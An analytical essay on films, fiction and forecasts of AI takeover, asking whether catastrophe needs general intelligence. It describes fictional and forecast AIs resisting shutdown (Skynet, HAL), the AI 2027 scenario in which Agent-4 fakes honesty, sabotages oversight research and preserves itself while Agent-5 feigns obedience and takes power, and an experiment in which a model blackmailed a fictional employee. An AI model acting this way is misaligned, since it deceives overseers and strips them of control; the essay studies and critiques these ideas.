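Hostility is the easiest trait to remove, since most of these plots already work without it. Self-awareness is nearly as easy. Suppose that Skynet doesn't become self-aware on August 29, but starts producing strange outputs, and its worried operators try to shut it down. Its programmers have programmed it to treat the loss of its command centre as the start of an enemy attack, so it launches its missiles and starts the same war as in *Terminator 2*.

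The silos in *WarGames* work in much the same way. They would fire if someone disconnected the computer, which protects it as effectively as a wish to survive would. The computer has no such wish, and the engineers built the protection because they were worried about a Soviet first strike.

A machine needs less understanding of people to launch the first attack than it seems. Skynet attacks Russia expecting it to retaliate, but a computer that launched by mistake would provoke the same retaliation. The computer in *WarGames* has no notion of deception, yet it deceives a room full of officers because its simulation appears on their screens. It also doesn't need a long plan, since people have already built and aimed the missiles.

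After these removals, the machine needs only the ability to start a launch and some fault or instruction that makes it do so. It needs a broad range of abilities only if the story continues past the launch. Skynet has to fight a resistance for decades, run factories and invent a cyborg that can walk into a police station. Colossus has to govern, which includes noticing conspiracies and judging which threats people will obey. The robots of *R.U.R.* have no single button to press, so they must defeat armies and seize factories all over the world. In general, a machine needs fewer abilities when people have already handed it more destructive power.

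In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL kills three of its victims by switching off their life support, which a timer could do, but it needs its broader abilities to learn that the astronauts are planning to disconnect it.

These conclusions are about plots, and a screenwriter can have missiles launch when a computer goes silent without explaining how. Removing a trait from a story shows that the story didn't need it, which helps rebut anyone who cites the films as proof that mass killing requires general intelligence.

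### Killers without general minds

Some writers have built whole stories around machines with few of the six traits. The most extreme example is Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), in which a spaceship lands on a desert planet to find out what happened to the crew of another ship. The planet's dominant machines are tiny metal flies, descendants of equipment that aliens left behind long ago. A single fly can do almost nothing, but when disturbed, the flies gather into clouds and produce magnetic fields strong enough to erase human memory. Their victims become as helpless as infants and die. The clouds also defeat the ship's most powerful war machine.

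One of Lem's scientists suggests that the flies won a long evolutionary struggle on the planet, in which larger and cleverer machines died out because they needed too much energy. The flies have no plan and no opinion about humans. The officers at first treat the flies as an enemy, but they have nobody to negotiate with or take revenge on, and the ship eventually leaves.

Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) starts with narrow machines that become less narrow over time. During a long war with the Soviet Union, American engineers make claws, small metal balls with blades that attack anything warm and alive. Soldiers on their own side wear a radiation tab that keeps the claws away. Automatic underground factories produce the claws and begin to design new ones without human help. Some of the new models look like a wounded soldier or a small boy with a teddy bear, and they get into bunkers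 by asking for help. Major Hendricks, the main character, sends a woman called Tasso to a base on the Moon before realizing that she is a machine too.

In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety", the early claws need only a heat sensor and blades, and they nearly win the war. Tasso, a later model that passes as human, lies, flirts and plans several steps ahead, so by the end the story does depict a machine with general intelligence. Dick makes the change gradual and never specifies when the claws acquire this intelligence. They were already killing on a huge scale without it, and they need it mainly to reach people who have learned to hide.

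The robot in "Metalhead" (2017), an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, has narrow abilities. It is a four-legged machine that hunts a woman named Bella across the countryside after she and two companions break into a warehouse. It tracks her with fragments it has fired into her body, unlocks doors and takes control of a van. When she hides up a tree, it waits underneath and shuts down to save power. It can vary its methods, but it only hunts. It never speaks, and the episode doesn't explain who made it or what happened to everyone else.

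In "Hated in the Nation" (2016), artificial bees replace the real ones, which have died out. The British government has secretly added face recognition to use them for surveillance. A hacker uses the bees in a public game, in which they kill whoever the most people have wished dead online. At the end they kill more than 387,000 people, all of whom had taken part. The bees can fly, pollinate, build hives and recognize a face. The hacker supplies the hostility, the planning and the understanding of people, as the terrorists do in the online film *Slaughterbots*, released a year later.

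In the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), a narrow failure causes extinction. Centuries before the main story, a company sells military robots that can manufacture copies of themselves and, in an emergency, turn plants and animals into fuel. One swarm stops accepting orders and consumes all life on Earth before anyone can break its encryption. The swarm is very good at fighting and copying itself, but it has no grievance and never declares its independence. The game also has a machine with a very broad mind, GAIA, which scientists build to shut down the swarm after everyone is dead and then bring life back.

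The film *Mercy* (2026) is a less clear example. In the Los Angeles of 2029, an AI called Judge Maddox acts as judge, jury and executioner. Chris Raven, a detective accused of murdering his wife, has 90 minutes to bring the computed probability of his guilt below 92%, or he will be executed in his chair. The AI questions Raven fluently and can draw on every camera, phone and database in the city, so its abilities seem considerably broader than its narrow job. It doesn't need to outwit anyone to kill, because lawmakers have given it the authority. It is also a poor model of a mass killer, because it tries people one at a time.

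Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University who studies robots in films, counts killer robots among the most realistic, according to Inverse's *The Most Realistic Robots Represented in Movies?*. That is easier to understand for a machine like the robot in "Metalhead" than for one like Skynet, because tracking and chasing are specific engineering problems, though difficult ones.

A defender of the depiction claim could answer that most of these stories are not uprisings. Lem's flies don't revolt against their makers, who are long dead, and the bees obey whoever controls them. That is fair, but it makes the claim partly true by definition, because a machine that can oppose its makers and act on that opposition already seems to have a mind. Disasters caused by simpler machines are then classed as accidents or murders and not counted. People who cite uprising films as evidence about what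 is dangerous are using a category that excludes most of the counterexamples.

### What two surveys of science fiction counted

*Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) examines 134 films and series containing 108 distinct fictional robots, from Maria in *Metropolis* (1927) to the killer in *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019). The researchers chose titles mostly for their current popularity and required only a score above 5 out of 10 on IMDb. About a third of the titles came from the last five years of the period, and fewer than 6% from before 1980. The researchers labelled each robot's appearance, job, intelligence and behaviour themselves.

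Of the 108 robots, 74 were humanoid, and 68 of those (92%) could interact with people at an almost human level. This partly supports the depiction claim, since conversation draws on many abilities. But the 92% excludes the 34 non-humanoid robots, which include HAL and the bees and robot dogs of *Black Mirror*. It would be most useful to know how often the dangerous machines in this group lack a general mind.

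Saffari and colleagues also graded intelligence on four levels. The lowest is accurate control of a machine's moving parts by a human operator. The second is the ability to carry out a mission under uncertainty, the third is the ability to make decisions based on circumstances, and the highest is self-awareness, which they define together with self-rule. They found few robots at the lower levels and suggest that an interesting plot may need a more intelligent machine. They also observe that fictional robots start wanting to survive once they reach the top two levels. The scale can't show whether a robot had broad abilities without self-awareness, because it treats self-awareness as the highest grade of intelligence.

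Most robots in the sample don't rebel. Of the 59 in the role of servant or assistant, 49 were considerably loyal to their owners. We can therefore learn only a little about uprisings from a count of all popular robots. The list includes six machines from the *Terminator* series but neither Colossus nor the *WarGames* computer. Nearly all the titles are in English, and the researchers consider the shortage of Japanese animation a serious gap.

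A second survey, *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022), scored 115 fictional AIs on separate traits, including consciousness and generality, meaning the versatility of an AI's abilities. Six critics and a novelist from the Japanese science fiction writers' association helped choose the AIs for their variety, social impact and originality. Two raters scored each AI between 0 and 1 on each trait, and their scores agreed closely. The researchers then used a statistical method to group characters with similar scores, and found four groups.

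| Group | Number of AIs | Average generality | Average consciousness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 18 | 0.04 | 0.08 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |
| Human | 46 | 0.41 | 0.85 | Astro Boy |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.34 | 0.84 | HAL 9000 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.79 | 0.81 | Skynet |

The 18 machines in the first group have almost no generality. Osawa and colleagues describe them as unintelligent automatic devices for specific problems, whose inflexibility often damages human society. They make up about one in six of the AIs these experts chose to collect. The group with high generality is not much larger, at 25. Even the human-like characters average only 0.41 for generality, perhaps because many of them do housework.

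HAL's place among the buddies is surprising, because this group consists of vehicles and equipment that help people with particular work. The group's 26 characters have an average generality of 0.34 in the researchers' table and 0.24 in their text, though HAL's own score may be higher. The grouping is defensible if one looks at HAL's job of running one ship, but someone who looks at its conversation and its interest in drawings will call it general. The same disagreement over whether to classify a machine by its duties or its abilities comes up with the judge in *Mercy*.

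Of the 115 AIs in this sample, 93 first appeared in novels and only seven in films, and nearly all come from Japan or the United States. The sample is therefore better evidence of what writers have imagined than of what most viewers have seen. According to the survey, every infrastructure AI in its collection dates from 1970 or later, but Clarke's telephone network (1964) and Jones's Colossus (1966) seem to belong in that group. Neither survey covers video games, so both omit *Horizon Zero Dawn*.

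The surveys suggest that the depiction claim is true of the most famous uprising films but doubtful for science fiction as a whole. Neither team selected stories because they contained an uprising or recorded which abilities a machine used when it killed, so nobody can calculate from their figures how often the claim holds. It seems safe to say that uprising films usually show machines with broad minds. Saying that they always do is wrong unless the definition of an uprising excludes the exceptions.

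### Whether self-awareness is a separate switch

Skynet becomes self-aware suddenly, on a specific date. The physicist David Deutsch thinks this gets the relationship between self-awareness and general intelligence backwards. In an essay published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he distinguishes behavioural self-awareness from the abilities that make a mind general. He argues that programmers could easily write software that passes the mirror test, in which an animal or machine uses a mirror to learn facts about itself. He supposes that nobody had bothered because the ability is trivial and fairly useless. Some apes pass the test, but Deutsch denies that this gives them any hint of general intelligence.

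He agrees that AGIs will be capable of self-awareness, but only "because they will be General". A mind that can understand every kind of thing can also understand itself. On this view, adding self-awareness to a missile computer would not make it general, and a general system would need no extra component to think about itself. It would probably not become self-aware on a single date, such as August 29, because its understanding of itself could grow along with its understanding of everything else.

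One objection is that Deutsch gets this result from a very demanding definition, under which a program that lacked even one cognitive ability characteristic of people would not be an AGI. If self-awareness is such an ability, every AGI has it by definition. The looser definition requires only *most* intellectual tasks, so a machine could be as good as people at law, engineering and medicine and still be very bad at describing its own workings or predicting its own behaviour. Under that definition, many AGIs might be self-aware without generality guaranteeing it.

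The word "self-awareness" also covers reasoning about oneself and having experiences, and Deutsch's argument applies only to the first. An accountant's program could in principle include itself in a list of the company's assets without feeling anything. Deutsch calls the problem of subjective experience "intimately connected" with AGI, but someone could accept his point about mirrors and still doubt that any computer program could have experiences. Altmeyer and colleagues also treat AGI as separate from consciousness, warning that people may misread spurious signs as evidence of AGI or of "other qualities like sentience and consciousness".

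The science fiction scores give this objection modest support. Osawa's buddies are highly conscious without being very general, which Deutsch could accept, since he says the same of animals that pass the mirror test. The infrastructure group is more relevant because its members have broad abilities. Their consciousness scores average 0.81, but vary so widely that a handful of the 25 must have little or no consciousness. Some writers have evidently imagined machines that have broad abilities but aren't conscious, though that doesn't prove such machines are possible.

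Deutsch's more recent remarks are harder to reconcile with the usual plots. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" rather than mechanically turning them into actions. If general intelligence requires this, a general machine could have a wish to survive, but it could also examine that wish and give it up. Skynet might qualify, since it abandons the job the military gave it, but Williamson's humanoids would not, because none of them can question whether the Prime Directive was a good idea, even though they can cook, build, nurse, operate on brains and run whole planets.

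## Documentaries and online videos that present takeover as a forecast

Over the past decade, campaigners, forecasters and documentary makers have produced films and videos that, unlike *The Terminator*, are meant to get people to prepare for AI disasters. Most begin with a machine that has general intelligence or soon acquires it. The best-known exception is a short film about drones.

### *Slaughterbots*

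In *Slaughterbots* (2017), a seven-minute film, a company's chief executive shows an audience a drone the size of his palm. Fox News' *UC Berkeley professor's 'Slaughterbots' video on killer drones goes viral* describes the drone flying back to the stage and crashing into a dummy's forehead. The executive then says that a $25 million order buys enough drones to kill half a city. Later, swarms of the drones hunt down political activists and American lawmakers, according to *'Slaughterbots' Video Depicts a Dystopian Future of Autonomous Killer Drones*.

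Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the film with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the production company came up with the sales presentation and that the institute paid for the film. The film was meant to win support for a global ban on killer robots. According to Common Dreams (2017), Russell and the institute showed it in Geneva while government experts were meeting there to discuss autonomous weapons.

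The drones in *Slaughterbots* fly themselves, recognize faces and work in swarms, and each carries three grams of explosive, according to DroneDJ, a news site about drones. A company makes them, a buyer chooses the victims, and the drones find and kill those people. The drones don't need to understand why anyone wants their targets dead. The video forecasts mass killing rather than takeover, because no machine ends up in charge.

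Russell closes the film by telling viewers that it is "more than just speculation", because it combines technologies that already exist. The least supported part is probably the executive's boast that the drones he is selling can evade any countermeasure, since viewers have only his word for it. In *Special Newsletter*, Jones (2021) acknowledges on the institute's behalf that some critics called the scenario unrealistic. He introduces a sequel, *if human: kill()*, in which any group that wants to kill on a large scale can use such weapons.

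The first film quickly gained more than two million views on YouTube. It also prompted discussions at major think tanks, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), a notice from Russell's research centre. The Future of Life Institute's concern extends beyond narrow weapons, and its *Slaughterbots* (2017) page also lists a 2024 talk called "Why we should build Tool AI, not AGI".

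### The AI 2027 scenario

The story in *AI 2027*, an online scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, depends on general intelligence. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland is a forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They describe their goal as "predictive accuracy" and promised prizes for the best rival scenarios.

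The story splits into two endings in October 2027. The table follows the "race" ending, in which nearly everyone dies. The story doesn't identify which steps need general intelligence, so the last column is a judgement based on what the AI does at each step.

| Date in the story | Step | Does it need general intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses coding agents to make its algorithms improve 50% faster | No: skill at programming and research is enough |
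| February 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2 | No: spies and hackers do it |
| March 2027 | OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which programs better than any person | Not in principle: programming is one family of tasks |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher and secretly sabotages work that could expose its goals | Partly: research is one field, but deceiving colleagues requires some understanding of people |
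| October 2027 | A whistleblower reveals the warning signs, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | No: people decide |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, and Agent-5 wins the committee's trust | Yes, for the office politics |
| December 2027 to 2028 | Agent-5 advises politicians and commanders, enters the armed forces and manages the economy | Yes |
| 2028 | Agent-5 directs the construction of factories that make a million robots a month | Probably: it designs, plans and manages a whole industry |
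| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace deal and replace themselves with one shared successor | Yes |
| 2030 | The successor kills most people with biological weapons and the survivors with drones | Partly: making a weapon is a specialized job, but the AI must also manage without people afterwards |

General intelligence arrives late in this chain, as a product of the earlier steps. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research, and that research produces systems that are good at everything else. In July 2027, the company announces that it has achieved AGI. Anyone in the scenario who starts to worry only then has about five months, because December is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of staying in control.

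The later steps clearly need breadth, but they may need less brilliance than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid assuming that an AI could talk anyone into anything. They think the political part of their story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist, since many officials already want to believe it is safe and are afraid of falling behind China.

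OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mostly by rewarding it for succeeding at difficult tasks. The company can check its honesty only on questions with clear answers, so on other questions it learns to appear honest. This training gives it the goals of continuing its research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding losing power. It cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, because that happens constantly in the company's research, but the collective tries to preserve itself because that helps it achieve its other goals.

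Agent-5 has no reason to break out of its data centre, because appearing obedient gets it more responsibility and the job of designing its successor. It could perhaps seize power openly in December 2027, but people might still manage to shut it down, so it prefers to lobby, trade favours and wait.

AI 2027's *Summary* also describes the "slowdown" ending. OpenBrain returns to a less capable model, brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning people can read. It eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials, so humans keep control, though most people have very little of it. The committee turns out to be fairly benevolent, but nobody can remove it.

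In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that *AI 2027* was meant to match what its authors thought most likely on the most important points, such as the dates and whether the AI becomes hostile to its makers' aims. They then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely, such as the AI's exact goals. As with any detailed forecast, the complete story is therefore much less probable than its main steps. Readers may not notice this, because details also make a story more convincing.

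Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the most substantial objection to the ending. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he accepts the story for the sake of argument until the AI starts killing people. He argues that because medicine in the story can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, people should also have much better defences against disease than they do today. He considers biological extermination far from certain once both sides have advanced technology.

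One answer, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, is that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any plan humans can describe. This may be true, but it makes the forecast very hard to test, because whenever a plan is shown to fail, a defender of the forecast can assume an unspecified better one. The scenario itself supports a more specific answer. By 2030 the AI runs the factories and has captured governments and the media, so it would probably control the defences too. Buterin's objection is much stronger against an AI that attacks early, while people still control laboratories and hospitals.

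### How the authors have revised their dates

In April 2025 the authors considered 2027, the year in the title, the single most likely year for AGI, but it was never a confident prediction. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gave AGI a 50% chance of existing, was already 2028. The median can be later than the most likely year because some of the other possibilities lie decades ahead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander admits that they kept the old year partly because "it would be annoying to change".

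Over the next nine months, the median forecasts for AGI moved later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, puts Kokotajlo's January 2026 median at the end of 2030. Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. The group defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter definition than usual. Newspapers reported the shift as an expert delaying the destruction of humanity. The group complains that several of them exaggerated the change by comparing its old most likely year with a new median.

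*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved both medians earlier again, by about a year and a half, because coding agents had improved faster than expected. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at roughly 70% to 90%. Some predictions had failed. China did not seem to have merged its AI projects into one, and the survey chosen to measure public attention to AI showed no increase.

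The most dramatic revision came on 10 November 2026. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Three months earlier, the probability of this was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

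All of them now expect that AI able to replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. The forecasts have shifted by years in both directions, so there is little reason to trust any exact date. But even the latest of these medians, Lifland's 2035, was only nine years away, so the forecasts give little support for dismissing the danger on the grounds that AGI is remote.

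### Video versions, animations and interviews

Far more people have probably seen the scenario in a video than have read its long text. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and encourages people to work on AI risk, released *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* in July 2025. A YouTube channel called Species made another version. Each has several million views. Both follow the race ending closely, so they assume the same abilities and show the same events leading to human deaths. A video has to show unlikely details as vividly as the likely main steps, so viewers can easily miss Lifland's distinction between the two.

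Kurzgesagt, a German animation studio with more than 20 million subscribers, is more abstract in *A.I. ‐ Humanity's Final Invention?* (2024), which also has millions of views. The video starts with the evolution of human intelligence, then describes narrow AI and a hypothetical AGI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. Its argument is that intelligence gave humans power over other animals and could give a machine power over humans. It focuses more on that comparison than on how people would die.

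Rational Animations, a smaller channel devoted largely to AI safety, puts humans in the AI's position in *That Alien Message*, based on a story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Humans live inside a simulation run by aliens who think far more slowly than they do. The humans work out what the aliens' world is like from scraps of data, hide their abilities and trick an alien into building something for them. Viewers see the escape from the side of the cleverer minds, who are not monsters. But the story assumes that intelligence can extract a great deal from very little information, which is one of the claims a sceptic would dispute.

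Some of the starkest forecasts in late 2026 come from long interviews with researchers. In the 99-minute video *Paul Christiano* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel interviews Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano gives a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown. He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave humans very little chance of controlling it.

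Patel then brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a more sceptical researcher. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed that even a 20% chance justifies a serious plan. They also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and whether the fairly pleasant behaviour of current AIs is good evidence of this. That second disagreement matters more for a forecast of takeover, because an AI can be more capable than every expert without wanting to take over.

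### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) brought similar forecasts to cinemas. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell. Roher was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would live in. *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) reports that Roher interviewed more than 40 experts, after his team held preliminary interviews with about 140. His interviewees include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky.

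The documentary's forecast depends on AGI, which Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, describes as the point at which AI "no longer needs us and can operate on its own". This describes independence rather than breadth of ability, so a narrow system that runs without people would partly qualify. Tallerico also refers to a "sentient AGI", which adds consciousness as a further property. One interviewee suggests that such a machine might treat humans as people treat ants when they want to build a road. The comparison explains why a machine might kill people without hating them, but not how it would get the power to do it.

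The film had a small cinema audience. The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026) lists 786 American cinemas, an opening weekend of $646,020 and a total of $1,271,825 after two weeks. At about $12 a ticket, that is around 100,000 people. A home release followed in April, so the full audience is larger. The online versions of *AI 2027* have almost certainly reached many more people, even though many YouTube viewers leave early and some watch twice.

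The harshest criticism is about how the film chooses and treats its experts. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that the film gives predictions of extinction the same standing as mainstream computer science. She objects that it places Yudkowsky alongside Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision, and complains that it never tells viewers how extreme some speakers' other proposals are. Other reviewers she quotes find Roher too gentle with everybody, which benefits the company leaders as much as the pessimists. One compares the first half to an overlong advertisement for the technology because it challenges the most extravagant hopes and fears so little.

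The charge of false balance holds only if the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side, and the film's experts disagree about whether it is. Weiss-Blatt's objections to particular claims that Roher lets pass are more convincing. When Roher asks whether anyone taught an Anthropic model to blackmail a fictional employee, the researcher Jeffrey Ladish replies that it learned to do so on its own. Weiss-Blatt points out that the experimenters tried hundreds of prompts and put strong pressure on the model. Both accounts could be true, since researchers can search for a situation that produces blackmail without teaching the model to blackmail. Viewers need to know about the search to judge how alarming the result is.

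She also questions the role of Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, whose views gradually become the film's position. His organization received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which also paid for *Slaughterbots*. The grant is a good reason not to present him as a neutral voice between two camps, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong.

Harris hoped the film would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change. Roher, who at first refused the producers' invitation, gave a more personal account, saying at the premiere that the film was really about his family. Silverstein similarly defends it as a film that is never presented as neutral, though he was writing for the Sundance festival, which had chosen to show it. Tallerico thinks its best quality is that it tries to start a conversation rather than reach a conclusion. These defences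 answer the complaint that Roher should have been a referee, but not the complaint about unchallenged facts, because the director of a personal film can still check what its speakers say.

### *Artificial* and the danger from people

Luca Guadagnino's drama *Artificial* (2026) follows the rise of OpenAI and has no rogue machine. Andrew Garfield plays a scheming Sam Altman, and Yura Borisov plays Ilya Sutskever, the scientist who tries to stop him. In *We saw 'Artificial' before everyone else*, Bogen (2026) describes AI in the film as an extension of human ambition, without the hesitation and compassion that normally restrain it. The film assumes very little about what AI can do by itself, because the danger comes from executives who use it to gain power and profit.

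Bogen reports that Amazon MGM, which backed the $40 million production of *Artificial*, shelved the film because of Amazon's business ties with OpenAI. Other large studios kept away until the distributor Neon bought it, and it premiered at the New York Film Festival in October. Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, calls it despairing but also exhilarating. It is a drama about recent events rather than a forecast, but it shows a few people with a great deal to gain deciding whether to go on, which *AI 2027* also depends on.

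### What the forecasts keep from the film plot

In nearly all the takeover forecasts, the AI acts without malice, much as it does in the stories of Skynet and HAL. *AI 2027* uses insects and *The AI Doc* uses ants to illustrate the AI's indifference to humans. The forecasts also leave out the moment when the AI becomes conscious. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's goals drift gradually during training.

*AI 2027* has robots but no war between them and humans. Factories build millions of robots with human permission, and by the time the robots could fight, nobody is resisting. This is closer to the gradual surrender in Samuel Butler's 1863 letter than to *The Terminator*. The race ending has no hidden source code or central processor for a hero to destroy. The nearest equivalent is the committee's vote, which the humans lose by two votes.

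The forecasts still portray AI as a single general mind. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs hundreds of thousands of copies of its AI, but they work together, and the scenario treats them as one character, "Agent-4", with its own goals. When a rival appears in China, the two AIs make a deal and end up as one system, much as Colossus and Guardian join forces in the 1970 film. Real copies might instead quarrel or report one another, and rival systems might go on competing for decades. A forecast with many disagreeing AIs would be harder to follow, but the people in it might have more chances to keep control.

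These forecasts also keep the sudden defeat, at least on the surface. In *AI 2027*, most people die within hours, after a period of extraordinary prosperity. Humans had lost control more than two years earlier, in a way that looked like good government. An audience that remembers only the final attack will conclude that the danger is a weapon, though most of the story is about how people came to trust the AI.

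*AI 2027* gives reasons for each step, so its reliance on general intelligence deserves more weight than a screenwriter's. But it describes only one route to disaster, a takeover by a general machine, and was not written to test whether a collection of narrower machines could do the same.

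## The argument that without general intelligence there is no danger

People who forecast an AI takeover and people who reassure the public about it usually both picture a machine with intelligence as general as a person's. Forecasters try to estimate when such a machine might exist. Reassuring commentators point out that it doesn't exist yet, and many of their readers conclude that AI isn't dangerous.

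### The film as a checklist

When *Terminator: Dark Fate* came out in the autumn of 2019, journalists asked researchers whether anything like it could happen. BBC News' *Why Terminator* compares the film's machines with real ones, feature by feature. The cyborgs run and fight, but Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the University of Montreal, says that the best systems of the day could not control the body of a mouse. Real programs could play Go or recognize faces, but struggled to do a second task well. Edward Grefenstette, then a research scientist at Facebook, says of the uncontrollable, all-powerful AI in such films, "that's not going to happen".

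Other commentators focused on whether AI was sentient or self-aware. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told an interviewer in 2015 that most people he talked to didn't think AI was on a path to sentience or consciousness. An NBC News article about *Dark Fate*, which Euronews (2019) republished, noted that AI may not yet have self-awareness.

Skynet has no body when it starts its war, and the plot doesn't need it to be self-aware either. People who compare real machines with the film can easily miss this, because any feature the machines lack seems reassuring, whether or not the disaster depended on it. General intelligence is a more serious candidate for a necessary feature, since taking over the world plausibly requires many different skills.

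Both articles are less reassuring as a whole than these passages. Later in the BBC article, the writer calls the idea of "relatively dumb AI systems" in charge of killing machines terrifying, and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson is glad that the film gets people thinking about autonomous weapons. NBC's experts warn that military AI could bring about its own "Judgement Day". One of them, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, compares AI to a pencil, a tool whose effects depend on the people using it.

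### The dismissal as premises and a conclusion

That simpler message is the dismissal, which has three steps:

1. An AI takeover would require AGI.
2. AGI does not exist.
3. Therefore, there is no danger from AI.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises show only that an AI takeover can't happen today. They don't show that nobody will ever build general intelligence, which several rich companies are racing to do. They also don't rule out other dangers from AI that don't require general intelligence.

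The conclusion that there is no danger also depends on the assumptions that takeover is the only danger from AI worth worrying about and that AGI is so far off that preparing for it now would be pointless. Commentators often leave both unstated, so the argument seems to need little more than the fact that AGI doesn't exist.

Even the valid part of the argument is only partly reassuring. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a takeover requires AGI and 90% sure that AGI doesn't exist. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong could be as high as 20%, so together they guarantee only an 80% chance that a takeover is impossible today. This person has no reason to panic, since most things that are possible today won't happen today, but they can't conclude that there is no danger.

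Grefenstette's full argument is more careful than "that's not going to happen". He said that people who talk about the risks of AI typically have AGI in mind, and that AGI was "an unrealistic prospect" because recent progress had focused on very specific skills in controlled domains. He treated the link between AGI and catastrophe as an assumption made by worried people, and his own evidence was decent evidence that AGI would not arrive in the next few years. It could not show that AGI would never arrive, because it concerned what researchers were good at in 2019, and the same BBC article reports that the field was unsure how fast machine intelligence would advance even over the next five years.

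Pomeroy repeats Grefenstette's statement in *Return of the killer robots*, a World Economic Forum article from the same autumn, but comments that it is unlikely to reassure everyone, given drone warfare and the spread of automation. He then lists five memorable killer robots from the screen. One of them, the machine from "Metalhead", is a fictional counterexample to the claim that killer machines need general intelligence, since he describes it as having a single instruction, to hunt and kill humans.

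### Ng and the population of Mars

Ng is unusual in stating the assumption about time openly. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that the robotics site Robohub (2015) listed in February 2015, he says he doesn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People may colonize Mars, he says, and in hundreds of years it may be crowded and polluted, but nobody can do anything productive about that now. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he used a shorter version of this comparison at a conference a year later. Both times, he was much more worried about jobs.

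In an undated interview for Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*, Ng directly connects the films with AGI. He says that general intelligence makes people picture evil robots enslaving everyone, that almost all recent projects are specialized, and that general intelligence might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

Ng thought something was missing because translation programs had read more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could in a lifetime, yet still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that humans learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. That is a reason to expect a delay, but not a basis for estimating its length, and Ng himself said he didn't know whether it would be hundreds of years or thousands. Eleven years later, the leading models work across most intellectual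 fields.

The comparison with Mars also assumes that people will see the problem coming. Mars would fill up over generations and anyone could count the inhabitants, so waiting until the problem was obvious would work well there. Waiting could work badly for AI, because there is no such simple measure of progress toward AGI and people already disagree about whether it has arrived.

Ng's claim that nobody could do productive work on the problem is a stronger argument than his timeline for AGI. If the claim were true, worrying would be useless however near AGI was. But AGI being far off isn't enough to prove it, because some preparations take a long time.

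### Expert interviews from 2020

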